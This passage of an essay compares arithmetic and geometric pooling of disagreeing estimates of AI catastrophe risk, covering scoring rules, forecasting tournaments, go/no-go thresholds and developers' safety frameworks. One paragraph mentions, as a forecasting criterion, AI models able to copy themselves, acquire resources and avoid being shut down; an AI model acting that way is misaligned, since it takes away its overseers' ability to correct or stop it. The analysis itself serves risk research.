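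In *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015), Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues call this avoidable loss the elementary score at threshold c. Every scoring rule that rewards honest forecasts is a weighted sum of elementary scores over all thresholds. Shuford, Albert and Massengill published a version of this result in 1966, and in 1989 the statistician Mark Schervish explained it in terms of decisions.

The Brier score gives every threshold the same weight, 2. If the forecast is p and the event does not happen, the mistakes are at thresholds below p, and they add up to a Brier score of 2∫₀ᵖ c dc = p². If the event happens, the mistakes are at thresholds from p upwards, and they add up to a Brier score of 2∫ₚ¹ (1 − c) dc = (1 − p)².

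The log score gives threshold c a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)), which is 4 at a threshold of 50%, about 101 at 1% and about 1,001 at 0.1%. With this weight, the same two sums become ∫₀ᵖ dc/(1 − c) = −ln(1 − p) and ∫ₚ¹ dc/c = −ln p. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, point out that this spreads the weight evenly over the log odds of the threshold.

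Forecasts of 1.04% and 5.05% lead to different decisions only when the decision threshold is between them. Thresholds in that range have 4% of the Brier score's total weight. The log score's total weight is infinite, but these thresholds have about 18% of the weight it gives to thresholds between 1% and 99%.

For example, suppose that 100 of the 847 Metaculus questions had been like the two companies' case, with a geometric pool of 1.04% and an arithmetic pool of 5.05%, and that the geometric pool had been exactly right about all of them. Those questions would have added only 0.0002 to its average lead in Brier score, which was 0.008 with equal weights, and 0.003 to its lead in log score, which was 0.029. If the arithmetic pool had been right instead, the geometric pool would still have scored better overall by a wide margin on both measures.

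The two scores can also rank the pools differently. If catastrophes followed 2.8% of such releases, 1.04% would get the better Brier score because it is closer to 2.8% in percentage points. But 5.05% would get the better log score, which penalizes the lower forecast heavily each time a catastrophe happens. This also happens in practice. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) includes two forecasting systems that the scores rank in opposite orders.

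One remedy is to count only the thresholds that a decision-maker might use. Flores and colleagues derive versions of both scores that do this, partly because medical statisticians complained that the ordinary Brier score gives weight to thresholds no doctor would consider. If a group of developers knew that its threshold would be between 0.5% and 6%, a Brier score limited to that range would give 73% of its weight to the interval where the two pools disagree. Ehm and colleagues suggest plotting the average elementary score at every threshold, so that readers can look up the score at their own. Either method would keep ordinary questions from outweighing the rare ones, but the group would still need rare questions with known answers.

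### How many questions it would take

Suppose the two companies' geometric pool is 1.04% and their arithmetic pool is 5.05% on every question in an independent set. An outcome without a catastrophe is then 1.042 times as likely under the geometric pool (0.9896/0.9495), and a catastrophe is 4.84 times as likely under the arithmetic pool. One catastrophe therefore cancels the evidence from about 38 questions without one.

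The logarithms of these factors add up from question to question, so their average shows how fast evidence accumulates. If 1.04% is the true frequency, the average evidence per question is

0.9896 × ln 1.042 − 0.0104 × ln 4.84 ≈ 0.0244

in favour of the lower figure. Evidence of 20 to 1 corresponds to ln 20, or 3.0, and 3.0/0.0244 is about 120 questions. If 5.05% is the true frequency, the average is 0.0404 in favour of the higher figure, and about 75 questions are enough.

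These are averages, and the actual result would depend a great deal on luck. The table shows what 120 questions might reveal.

| Catastrophes in 120 questions | Chance if 1.04% is right | Chance if 5.05% is right | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 0.2% | about 140 to 1 for 1.04% |
| One | 36% | 1.3% | 28 to 1 for 1.04% |
| Two | 23% | 4.0% | 5.6 to 1 for 1.04% |
| Three | 9% | 8.4% | almost none |
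| Four or more | 4% | 86% | 23 to 1 for 5.05% |

Even if the geometric pool were exactly right, 120 questions would have roughly a one-in-three chance of not producing 20-to-1 evidence in its favour. If the true frequency were about 2.6%, both pools would be equally wrong by log score, so no number of questions would separate them on that measure.

No set of a hundred or so comparable questions exists for AI catastrophe, although that is not many by the standards of forecasting websites, and seismologists get far more from a single year by dividing the Earth into small areas. At ten comparable releases a year, 120 releases would take twelve years, and nobody would wait for the four or more catastrophes needed to favour the higher figure.

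In practice, the only evidence that could accumulate safely is a run of releases without a catastrophe. After 73 such releases, the odds would shift by a factor of 20 towards the geometric pool's 1.04% and away from the arithmetic pool's 5.05%. The same run would also favour the optimist's 0.1% over the geometric pool by 2 to 1, so it would support low estimates in general more than geometric pooling in particular. The evidence would also mainly concern models like those already released. A company that expects danger only from much more capable models would have predicted the same run, so it would have no reason to lower its estimate for the next model.

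### The 2022 tournament's first results

Related questions might test forecasters if catastrophes can't. A developer that predicts AI progress well over two or three years might deserve more trust in its long-run forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 questions to resolve, out of 172 in the 2022 tournament. Those 38 concerned bioweapons, nuclear weapons, green energy, carbon capture and AI.

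On questions in the experts' own fields, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. Individually, they failed to beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. Short-run tests in general have this weakness. A forecaster who assigns a 0% chance to each of twenty independent events whose true probability is 2% has a 67% chance of a perfect score.

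The groups differed more on AI. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to the actual results on three benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
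| QuALITY, comprehension of long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios of the two groups' probabilities would give evidence of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. They clearly were not independent, because faster progress in language models raises scores on all of these tests. Treating the results as a single surprise gives about 2.5 to 1. The right figure is between the two, probably nearer the lower one.

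The benchmark results are a reason to trust the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk only somewhat less. A superforecaster could have a low estimate because she expects slow progress, or because she expects people to keep control of even very capable systems. The results count against the first reason but have almost no bearing on the second. Among the superforecasters who answered a survey after the tournament, the median tournament forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225%. When the survey asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence, able to replace human labour cheaply, would arrive by 2070, their median was 1%. Correcting their view of the pace of progress might therefore raise their estimate about fourfold, which would still leave it well below many experts' estimates.

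On climate technology, however, the superforecasters were more accurate than the experts. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, while the actual cost was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the superforecasters' median was 0.32 million tonnes a year and the experts' was 0.60 million, while the actual figure was 0.01 million. The superforecasters seem to have expected slower change than the experts in both fields, which helped their accuracy on climate technology but hurt it on AI. Their low estimates of AI risk may partly reflect the same expectation of slow change, which is usually right but would be wrong in the cases that matter most here.

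Across all participants, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with views on long-run risk, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. So the tournament gives a group of developers no good reason to weight either optimists or pessimists more heavily. It also doesn't show that accuracy is irrelevant, because with only 38 questions, luck accounts for much of the difference between participants' scores, which makes any real correlation harder to see.

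The high estimates are also open to doubt. Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried other participants were. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they face little risk of being proved wrong soon. That could also apply to a developer with a commercial reason to believe its model is safe.

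Further short-run results may not settle much. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, describes a later project with 22 participants, in which a worried group put the risk from AI at about 25% and a sceptical group put it at 0.1%. The participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their minds. The best question they found would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the gap. The sceptics would have raised their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if an independent evaluator concluded that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But they gave that only about a 1% chance of happening, so they did not expect to change their minds.

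The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. As with the two companies, the event would be much stronger evidence than its absence. If Bostrom has affirmed it, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1.

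### Percentages and odds

Another difficulty is that the public's estimates fell roughly a millionfold when the tournament's organizers asked for odds instead of percentages. The 912 college graduates in their survey first gave median estimates of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, the organizers showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, from a coin flip to the 1-in-10-million chance that a newborn becomes US president, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI.

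The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so either could be responsible. People usually see percentages between 1% and 99%, and someone who means "possible but very unlikely" may choose 1% because it is the lowest number in that range. But a list with several one-in-a-million events could just as easily lower people's answers. Showing the same examples in both formats would separate the two effects.

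Specialists may give more consistent answers. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey of AI researchers describes three randomly assigned versions of a question about the risk. The median answer to each version was 5% or 10% in 2023. However, the versions differed in wording, such as whether they mentioned a period of a hundred years, and researchers might still answer very differently if asked for a probability in the form "1 in X".

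Forecasting Research Institute and Morris (2023) write in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that people usually treat a very unlikely event as if it couldn't happen, but give it too much weight once someone asks them to think about it. Asking for an estimate can therefore change it. It is an open question whether even skilled forecasters can tell a risk of 0.001% from one of 0.000001%, and Karger said in the interview that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". A commenter on the institute's post suspected that the errors are mainly overestimates, because people seldom think about one-in-a-hundred-million events and so use 0.001% for anything extremely unlikely.

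The effect of errors on pooling depends on whether they are shared or random. If every company's estimate of a small probability is too high by the same factor, both pools will be too high by about that factor, and neither rule has an advantage. But suppose that everyone in a large group believes the risk is 1%, and their stated figures scatter randomly around it with a tenfold spread in the odds. The geometric pool will then be about 1%, while the arithmetic pool will be about 5.8%. This is probably the best argument for geometric pooling from the study of small probabilities, but it applies only to the part of the disagreement that is random error.

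The institute hopes to test skilled forecasters in simulated worlds where researchers know the true probability of a rare event. Researchers could also use these worlds to test whether arithmetic or geometric pooling comes closer to the truth, without waiting for a catastrophe. Meanwhile, developers could roughly gauge the noise in their own estimates by asking each company's forecasters the same question twice, some weeks apart, once as a percentage and once as "1 in X". If a company's answers are 0.1% and 1%, a good part of a hundredfold disagreement with a rival could come from how its forecasters turn beliefs into numbers.

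## When does the choice of rule change a go or no-go decision?

The arithmetic and geometric pools lead to different decisions only when the group's threshold lies between them. The threshold depends on what the group would gain by going ahead and what it would lose in a catastrophe.

Holding a model back is a precaution, and its cost is the benefit that the group gives up. Call that benefit B, and let L be how much worse a release that ends in catastrophe would be than a safe one. With a pooled probability p, releasing the model is worth B − pL on average and holding it back is worth nothing, so the group should proceed only if

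p < B / L.

A release worth $20 billion with a possible loss of $1 trillion has a threshold of 2%. If the possible loss doubles, the threshold falls to 1%.

The decision depends heavily on whose gains and losses count, and this can settle it whichever pooling rule is used. Suppose a developer would gain $20 billion from a release and could lose at most its own value of $250 billion. Its private threshold is 8%, which is above both the arithmetic and geometric pools of estimates of 0.1% and 10%, so it would go ahead under either rule. If the public would gain another $40 billion and a catastrophe would cost the world $10 trillion, the threshold for society as a whole is 0.6%. That is below both pools, so the decision would be no-go under either rule.

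Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, makes a similar comparison without numbers. In it, the company promises to report on whether a model's risks are "justified by their corresponding benefits to the world". Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) raise a standard objection to putting numbers on that comparison in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. They call cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty, because it does not handle effects on public goods or hard-to-quantify harms well.

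A rough threshold can be enough to make the decision, even if it can't be trusted to the nearest tenth of a percent. If the release is worth $20 billion and the loss could be between $2 trillion and $20 trillion, the threshold is between 0.1% and 1%. Both pooled estimates are above 1%, so the group can decide against the release without a better estimate of the loss.

### Thresholds between 1.04% and 5.05%

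The table shows what each rule recommends for estimates of 0.1% and 10%.

| Threshold | Loss as a multiple of the benefit | Arithmetic pool (5.05%) | Geometric pool (1.04%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | stop | stop |
| 2% | 50 | stop | go |
| 5% | 20 | stop | go |
| 6% | about 17 | go | go |

The rules disagree when the loss would be between about 20 and 96 times the benefit. Near the ends of that range, small changes in the estimates can reverse a decision. At a threshold of 1%, lowering the optimist's estimate from 0.1% to 0.09% changes the geometric pool's result from no-go to go. At 5%, lowering the pessimist's estimate from 10% to 9.8% does the same for the arithmetic pool. Nobody can estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe that precisely, so a pooled estimate this close to the threshold doesn't reliably show whether the risk is above or below it.

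The two rules are more likely to lead to different decisions when the developers' estimates are further apart. Suppose the group's threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.1% and 10% on a logarithmic scale, so that it is as likely to be below 1% as above it. For estimates of 0.1% and 10%, the chance that the rules disagree is 34%. It falls to 12% for estimates of 0.3% and 3%, and to about 1% for 0.7% and 1.4%.

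When the threshold lies between the two pooled estimates, the two possible mistakes have different costs. With a benefit of $20 billion and a loss of $1 trillion, the threshold is 2%. If the true risk is 5.05% and the group goes ahead because it pooled geometrically, it gains $20 billion but takes on an expected loss of $50.5 billion, a net cost of $30.5 billion. If the true risk is 1.04% and the group stops because it averaged, it gives up $20 billion to avoid an expected loss of $10.4 billion, a net cost of $9.6 billion. The two mistakes are equally costly at a threshold of 3.05%, halfway between the pooled estimates. Above that, stopping wrongly costs more.

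In practice, the alternative to releasing a model is more often to delay it for further safety work than never to release it. The delay lowers the risk without removing it, so the group should compare B/L with the reduction in risk, where B is now the loss from the delay and L is still the loss in a catastrophe. If both companies think six more months of work would halve the risk, to 0.05% and 5%, the arithmetic pool falls by 2.5 percentage points and the geometric pool by 0.53. When B is 1% of L, the delay is therefore worthwhile under the arithmetic pool but not under the geometric pool. At the same 1% threshold, stopping was the better choice under both rules when it removed the risk entirely. Halving the risk instead lowers the range of thresholds where the rules disagree to between 0.53% and 2.5%, so a group can't work out that range once and use it for every decision.

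### One worried developer in a larger group

With n developers and a threshold t, the arithmetic pool is above the threshold exactly when the estimates add up to more than nt. A single estimate above nt is therefore enough to stop the release, whatever the other developers estimate. At a threshold of 1%, one developer can stop the release with an estimate above 5% in a group of five, 10% in a group of ten, or 20% in a group of twenty. In a group of a hundred or more, no developer can do this alone, because the estimate would have to exceed 100%.

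In practice, the worried developer's estimate can be lower than nt, because the others' estimates also count towards the total. If the other four each say 0.5%, their estimates add up to 2 percentage points, so the fifth needs just over 3%.

Under the geometric pool, no single estimate short of certainty is enough to stop the group regardless of the other estimates. The group stops if the developers' average log odds are above the log odds of the threshold, which are −4.60 for a threshold of 1%. A developer who says 0.1% is 2.31 below that level and one who says 10% is 2.40 above it, so the two companies' geometric pool is just over 1%. If four developers say 0.1%, the fifth has to be more than four times 2.31, or about 9.2, above the level, which requires an estimate of about 99%.

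| Estimate of each of the other four | Fifth estimate needed to stop, arithmetic pool | Fifth estimate needed to stop, geometric pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3.0% | 14% |
| 0.3% | 3.8% | 56% |
| 0.1% | 4.6% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 4.96% | 99.9999% |

The arithmetic column can never go above 5%, while the geometric column can approach 100%. So if a group of five averages its estimates and uses a threshold of 1%, a developer who becomes convinced that a release is more likely than not to end in catastrophe can always stop it. If the group pools geometrically, four colleagues who each say 0.1% might outweigh that developer.

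The geometric pool also lets a single developer overrule a worried majority. If four of five developers say 5%, their estimates add up to 20%, so the arithmetic pool is at least 4% and the fifth developer can't bring it below a 1% threshold. The geometric pool falls below 1% if the fifth developer's estimate is lower than about 1 in 73,000. A developer who has found a decisive reason why the model is harmless could honestly give such a low estimate, but one who is careless or wants the release to go ahead could give it too.

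Under arithmetic pooling, the near-veto held by a developer with a high estimate weakens as the group grows. Suppose one developer says 8% and four say 0.1%. The average is 1.68%, so a group with a threshold of 1% stops. If five more developers join and also say 0.1%, the average falls to 0.89% and the group goes ahead. This change is reasonable if the new members have studied the model independently, but not if they have merely adopted the others' view, because the group then has no new evidence.

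### Why a threshold needs a named rule

A threshold that suits one rule can be much too strict or too loose for the other. Suppose two companies agree on a threshold of 5% while they are averaging, and later switch to the geometric pool without changing it. If their estimates were 0.4% and 40%, the geometric pool would be 4.9% and the release would go ahead, although the average is 20%. Suppose instead that they set a threshold of 1% for the geometric pool and then switch to averaging. If their estimates were 0.02% and 2%, the average would be 1.01% and the companies would stop the release, although the geometric pool is only 0.2%.

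No fixed factor converts a threshold for the arithmetic pool into one for the geometric pool, because the ratio between the pools depends on how far apart the estimates are. The two companies' estimates differ by a factor of a hundred, so their arithmetic pool is about five times their geometric pool.

In principle, B/L doesn't depend on the pooling rule, because it comes from gains and losses and not from anyone's estimate of the risk. But groups may well set their thresholds by looking at past releases they considered acceptable. If the arithmetic average of the estimates for those releases never exceeded 3%, members might adopt 3% as their limit. That figure depends on the rule that produced the averages. If the estimates typically differed a hundredfold, the equivalent limit for the geometric pool would be about 0.6%. An agreement between developers should therefore state the pooling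 rule next to the threshold. Whether a cautious group should choose a rule that gives higher estimates or set a lower threshold is a separate question.

### Ten releases with the same disputed risk

Suppose the two companies plan ten releases, and their estimates of 0.1% and 10% apply to each one. As with a constant annual risk over ten years, the order of pooling and compounding affects the result. Pooling the estimates and then compounding gives a 40% chance of a catastrophe under the arithmetic pool and 10% under the geometric pool. Compounding each estimate first lowers the arithmetic result to 33% and raises the geometric result to 12%.

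If exactly one company is right about all ten releases, and each company is equally likely to be right, the chance of a catastrophe across the ten releases is 33%. The 40% figure is too high because it leaves out what the group learns from each safe release. A safe release is slightly more likely if the optimist is right, so it is evidence for the lower estimate.

| Release | Chance that the pessimist is right, if all earlier releases were safe | Risk of this release |
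|---|---|---|
| 1st | 50% | 5.05% |
| 5th | 40% | 4.0% |
| 10th | 28% | 2.9% |
| 24th | 8% | 0.9% |

Compounding 5.05% ten times would be correct if the uncertainty were independent from one release to the next. Tammet and colleagues give an example of averaging with this kind of uncertainty, in which a system receives questions about "Cambridge". Each question could mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts, regardless of what the last one meant. Uncertainty about safety theories carries over between releases, because if the pessimist is right that the safeguards fail in a particular way, they will probably fail that way next month too.

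The geometric figures are harder to interpret. A group can also get 1.04% for a single release by averaging, if it gives the pessimist a 9.5% chance of being right. With that weight, the chance of a catastrophe in ten releases is 7.1%, which is lower than both geometric figures. So three groups could agree on the risk of the next release and still put the risk over ten releases at 7%, 10% and 12%.

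The learning effect can also change a decision. Suppose the group uses the arithmetic mean of its members' estimates, and each release is worth 4.5% of the loss in a catastrophe. The first release has a 5.05% risk of catastrophe, so it should not go ahead on its own. But if the group commits to all ten releases and stops only after a catastrophe, it can expect to make 8.2 releases, worth 37% of the loss in total, against a 33% chance of catastrophe. The series looks worthwhile if each release is worth more than 4.02% of the loss.

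The calculation is correct, but it should make a group uneasy. The later releases look safer only because they happen in the cases where the earlier ones did no harm, and the group would learn that the pessimist was right through a catastrophe. The result also depends on the risk staying the same from one release to the next, but the pessimist's estimate might well rise if each model is more capable than the last.

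A threshold for single releases does not limit the total risk either. If the threshold is 1% and a group makes a hundred releases, each with an independent risk of 1%, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 63%. A group that cares about the total should set a yearly limit and divide it by the number of releases it expects that year.

### Existing limits for aircraft, reactors and AI

Aviation and nuclear power express their limits this way, per hour or per year. Ziosi and colleagues report that, under American aviation guidance, failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is "unacceptable", and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Operators must reduce risks between these two limits as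 far as is reasonably practicable.

These limits are far below both companies' estimates. The optimist's 0.1% for a single release is ten times the upper nuclear limit for a year, and it equals the risk that the aviation limit allows over a million flight-hours. The comparison is rough, because a release is not a plant-year and the nuclear figures concern deaths on a much smaller scale than an AI catastrophe. But the larger scale would normally call for a stricter limit. A group that adopted a limit of 1 in 10,000 would stop the release under either rule, because even the optimist's estimate exceeds it.

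The choice of rule can still matter when the threshold is low. Suppose that four developers put the risk at 1 in a million, a fifth puts it at 1%, and their threshold is 1 in 10,000. The arithmetic pool is 0.2%, twenty times the threshold, while the geometric pool is about 1 in 158,000, which is below it. With five developers and this threshold, any one developer with an estimate above 0.05% can stop the group under arithmetic pooling.

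The main rules for AI developers in late 2026 look quite different from those for aircraft and reactors.

| Rule | What it specifies | Does it set a maximum probability? |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation, United States | failures that prevent safe flight and landing | yes, per flight-hour |
| Nuclear power, United Kingdom | risk of death | yes, per plant-year |
| OpenAI | tiers of dangerous capability, and "acceptable" remaining risk | no |
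| Anthropic | capability thresholds, and a "strong argument" for safety above them | no |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | acceptance criteria with a safety margin | no, although developers may state risks as probabilities |

Ziosi and colleagues mention proposals for quantitative tiers of AI risk, but the numerical limits they quote come from the two older industries. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that such thresholds don't necessarily replace a risk estimate and can contain an unstated judgment about tolerable risk.

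Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, and at the "Critical" level the same condition applies during development. The framework sets no maximum probability, which would be a natural way to define "sufficiently minimized". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores OpenAI 0% on stating its risk tolerance fully in numbers, because the framework gives no probability for any specific risk.

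A capability threshold alone also does not work as a go or no-go threshold. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its new model, Astra, was the company's first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Reaching this level required stronger safeguards but did not bar release. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, had reported in August that the company was revising its safety framework after Astra came close to that level.

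OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* comes closer to a risk threshold. OpenAI (2026) published it in May to explain how its practices comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU code. The framework says that the company estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, from weapons such as biological ones and from loss of control, and does not deploy a model if the remaining risk is above acceptable levels. Whether a model has crossed a capability threshold is "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and the framework gives no formula for combining different people's estimates.

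According to the same document, OpenAI has kept a safety margin by treating models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. A group of companies that adopted this practice would still need a pooling rule, because its members could disagree about what they can rule out. If one evaluator sees a 2% chance that a model has crossed the threshold and another sees a 60% chance, the arithmetic pool is 31% and the geometric pool is 15%. If the companies count anything above 20% as "not ruled out", the model needs the stronger safeguards under the arithmetic rule but not under the geometric rule.

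Anthropic's policy has moved away from a fixed level of acceptable risk. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance research organization GovAI, the first version called for safeguards that would keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, and committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put them in place. The third version, from February 2026, dropped the commitment to do this regardless of what competitors do. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the world could become less safe. In December, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, which took effect in July, as its current policy.

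The policy's industry-wide recommendation is that developers make a "strong argument" for safety once their models reach certain capabilities. It acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and suggests that outside bodies should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate. An outside body would then settle the disagreement, instead of a rule that averages the developers' estimates. That body would still need a standard for adequacy, and if it had several members, it could face the same problem of combining different estimates.

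Some of Anthropic's thresholds contain numbers, but not probabilities of catastrophe. One threshold is met if the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate and it is plausible that automated research is largely responsible. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock market filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Even a capability threshold can therefore depend on a forecast, to which experts might assign different probabilities.

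Where Anthropic does assess the overall risk, it often uses words rather than numbers. Its *Risk Report* (2026) describes undetected severe, pervasive misalignment in section headings as "very unlikely", and catastrophic harm from it as "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Suppose a reader takes the second phrase to mean a 60% chance of mitigation. If "very unlikely" means 1%, the risk from this source is 0.4%, but if it means 5%, the risk is 2%. At a threshold of 1%, the two readings lead to opposite decisions even before this estimate is pooled with others.

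The EU code allows both approaches. As Ziosi and colleagues describe it, developers may express a risk as a score such as "moderate", as a combination such as "unlikely" and "high impact", or as a range of probabilities with a range of damage in euros. They must also include a safety margin for improvements to a model after its assessment, for tests that fail to bring out its full abilities and for safeguards that people get around. A single developer could therefore report a range such as 0.1% to 10%, and would then face the same problem as the two companies. The midpoint of that range is 5.05% on the ordinary scale and 1.04% in log odds.

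American state laws mainly require developers to publish their own rules. California's law already does so, and New York's RAISE Act will from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). To meet California's requirements, OpenAI's governance framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. This defines the size of the harm, which is half of what a group would need to define a catastrophe estimate, but not how likely the harm is allowed to be. GovAI notes that companies' frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in both states and for the EU's AI Act. That may be one reason the laws did not introduce a probability that the companies had never used.

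As OpenAI, Anthropic, and Ziosi and colleagues describe them, these AI rules do not specify a pooling rule. Each company decides about its own models, so it doesn't need to combine its estimates with a rival's. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, which the company's leaders accept or reject.

A numerical threshold would also require better evidence than developers have now. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It treats full safety cases, the detailed risk arguments that other dangerous industries use, as a goal, and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

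Companies can still stop without a numerical risk estimate. On 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the pause was meant to make sure safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development.

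## Should caution go into the pooled probability or into the threshold?

A group that wants to be especially careful about catastrophe can choose a pooling rule that gives higher probabilities, or it can pool for accuracy and lower the risk threshold above which it won't proceed. Defenders of arithmetic averaging mostly argue that the average is the right probability to act on, though it may look like a way to add caution because it gives a higher figure than geometric pooling for small risks.

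### Ord's gamble

Toby Ord's main example is a choice between an option that is certainly worth 10 and a gamble that is worth 500 with probability p and otherwise nothing. The gamble is better if p is above 10/500, or 2%. One expert puts p at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%. The arithmetic pool of these estimates is 5.05%, which makes the gamble worth 25.25 and therefore better than the safe option. The safe option is better under the geometric pool of 1.04%, because the gamble is then worth 5.2.

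Ord then lowers the second expert's estimate to one in a billion. The arithmetic pool hardly changes, and the gamble is still worth 25. The geometric pool falls to about 1 in 95,000, which makes the gamble worth 0.005. Even with a prize of 500,000, the gamble would be worth only 5.3, which Ord finds crazy when one of the two experts gives a 10% chance of winning.

Suppose that holding a model back would lose 10 units of value and a catastrophe would lose 500. If two estimates of the catastrophe's probability are 10% and 0.1%, a group that averages them would hold the model back, while a group that pools them geometrically would release it. If the lower estimate were one in a billion, the geometric group would release the model even when a catastrophe would lose 500,000 units.

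The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues that decisions depend on probabilities, not log odds, which is a general reason to accept Ord's verdict. A catastrophe with probability p and loss L has an expected loss of pL, so every extra percentage point adds the same amount. If L is $1 trillion and a worried company raises its estimate from 1% to 3%, the expected loss by its estimate rises by $20 billion. If an optimistic company lowers its estimate from 0.01% to one in a billion, the expected loss by its estimate falls by only about $100 million. But the optimist's change is about ten times as large in log odds, so it moves the geometric pool much more.

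Jaime Sevilla, who recommends the geometric pool, once suggested that the choice of rule would matter little in cost-benefit analysis, because expected value is linear in the probability and the probability doesn't change much. In his example, four estimates of the annual risk of nuclear war, from 0.39% to 2.21%, have an arithmetic pool of 1.10% and a geometric pool of 0.84%. The difference is only 0.26 percentage points, but if the war would cause a loss of $1 trillion, it changes the expected loss by $2.6 billion a year.

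Linearity alone does not favour averaging, though, because the expected loss is proportional to the probability whether that probability is 1.04% or 5.05%. To get 5.05%, Ord also needs the mixture reading, which gives each expert an even chance of being right. He says he usually models such cases this way.

A commenter on Mennen's essay gives a case where equal weights are clearly wrong. Nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million, and a tenth says 1 in 10. The average is about 1 in 100, which makes a cheap ticket look like a bargain. A reply points out that the tenth person can also be right. Nine people might put the chance of catching a virus with a certain genetic sequence at 1 in 100 million, reasoning only from the length of the sequence. The tenth might have looked it up and found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. The numbers are the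 same in both cases, so the group has to know something about the people who gave them to choose the weights.

Mennen has another argument, which I think is harder to resist once it is put in terms of developers' future opinions.

A group's present probability should be the average of the probabilities it might end up with, weighted by how likely it is to end up with each. If the two companies think an investigation is equally likely to bring them to 0.1% or to 10%, their probability today must be 5.05%. A probability of 1.04% can also be consistent, but only if they think the chance of ending up at 10% is less than one in ten. Members may find it easier to estimate that chance than to say which mean they prefer.

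### How long will an institution last?

Ord does not defend averaging in every case. Suppose 0.1% and 10% are estimates of the annual chance that an institution fails, and a decision's value depends on how many years the institution lasts. A constant annual risk of p gives an expected life of 1/p years, which is about 20 years for the arithmetic pool and 96 for the geometric pool. But if each expert is equally likely to be right, the expected life is the average of 10 and 1,000 years, or 505 years. That corresponds to an annual risk of 0.198%, the harmonic mean of the two estimates.

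Another commenter generalized the example, suggesting that if an option's value depends on some function of the probability, the group should average that function over the estimates and then convert the result back into a probability.

| What the value is proportional to | Equivalent single probability for 0.1% and 10% |
|---|---|
| The probability, as with the expected loss from one release | 5.05% |
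| The log odds | 1.04% |
| One divided by the probability, as with expected years until failure | 0.198% |

If we treat the developers' estimates as an equally weighted mixture, the geometric pool is right only if gains or losses are proportional to the log odds, which is rare outside forecasting contests.

The average misleads in the lifespan example because the calculation applies it unchanged every year. As with the ten releases, each safe year is evidence for the optimist, so the estimated risk should fall over time. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the institution has a 45% chance of lasting a century, compared with 0.6% at a constant annual risk of 5.05% (the average) and 35% at a constant 1.04% (the geometric figure). The geometric figure happens to come closer, but the risk in the first year is still 5.05%. A group deciding on a single release needs the first-year figure,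 while a group planning a decade of releases needs to average the experts' survival probabilities over the whole decade.

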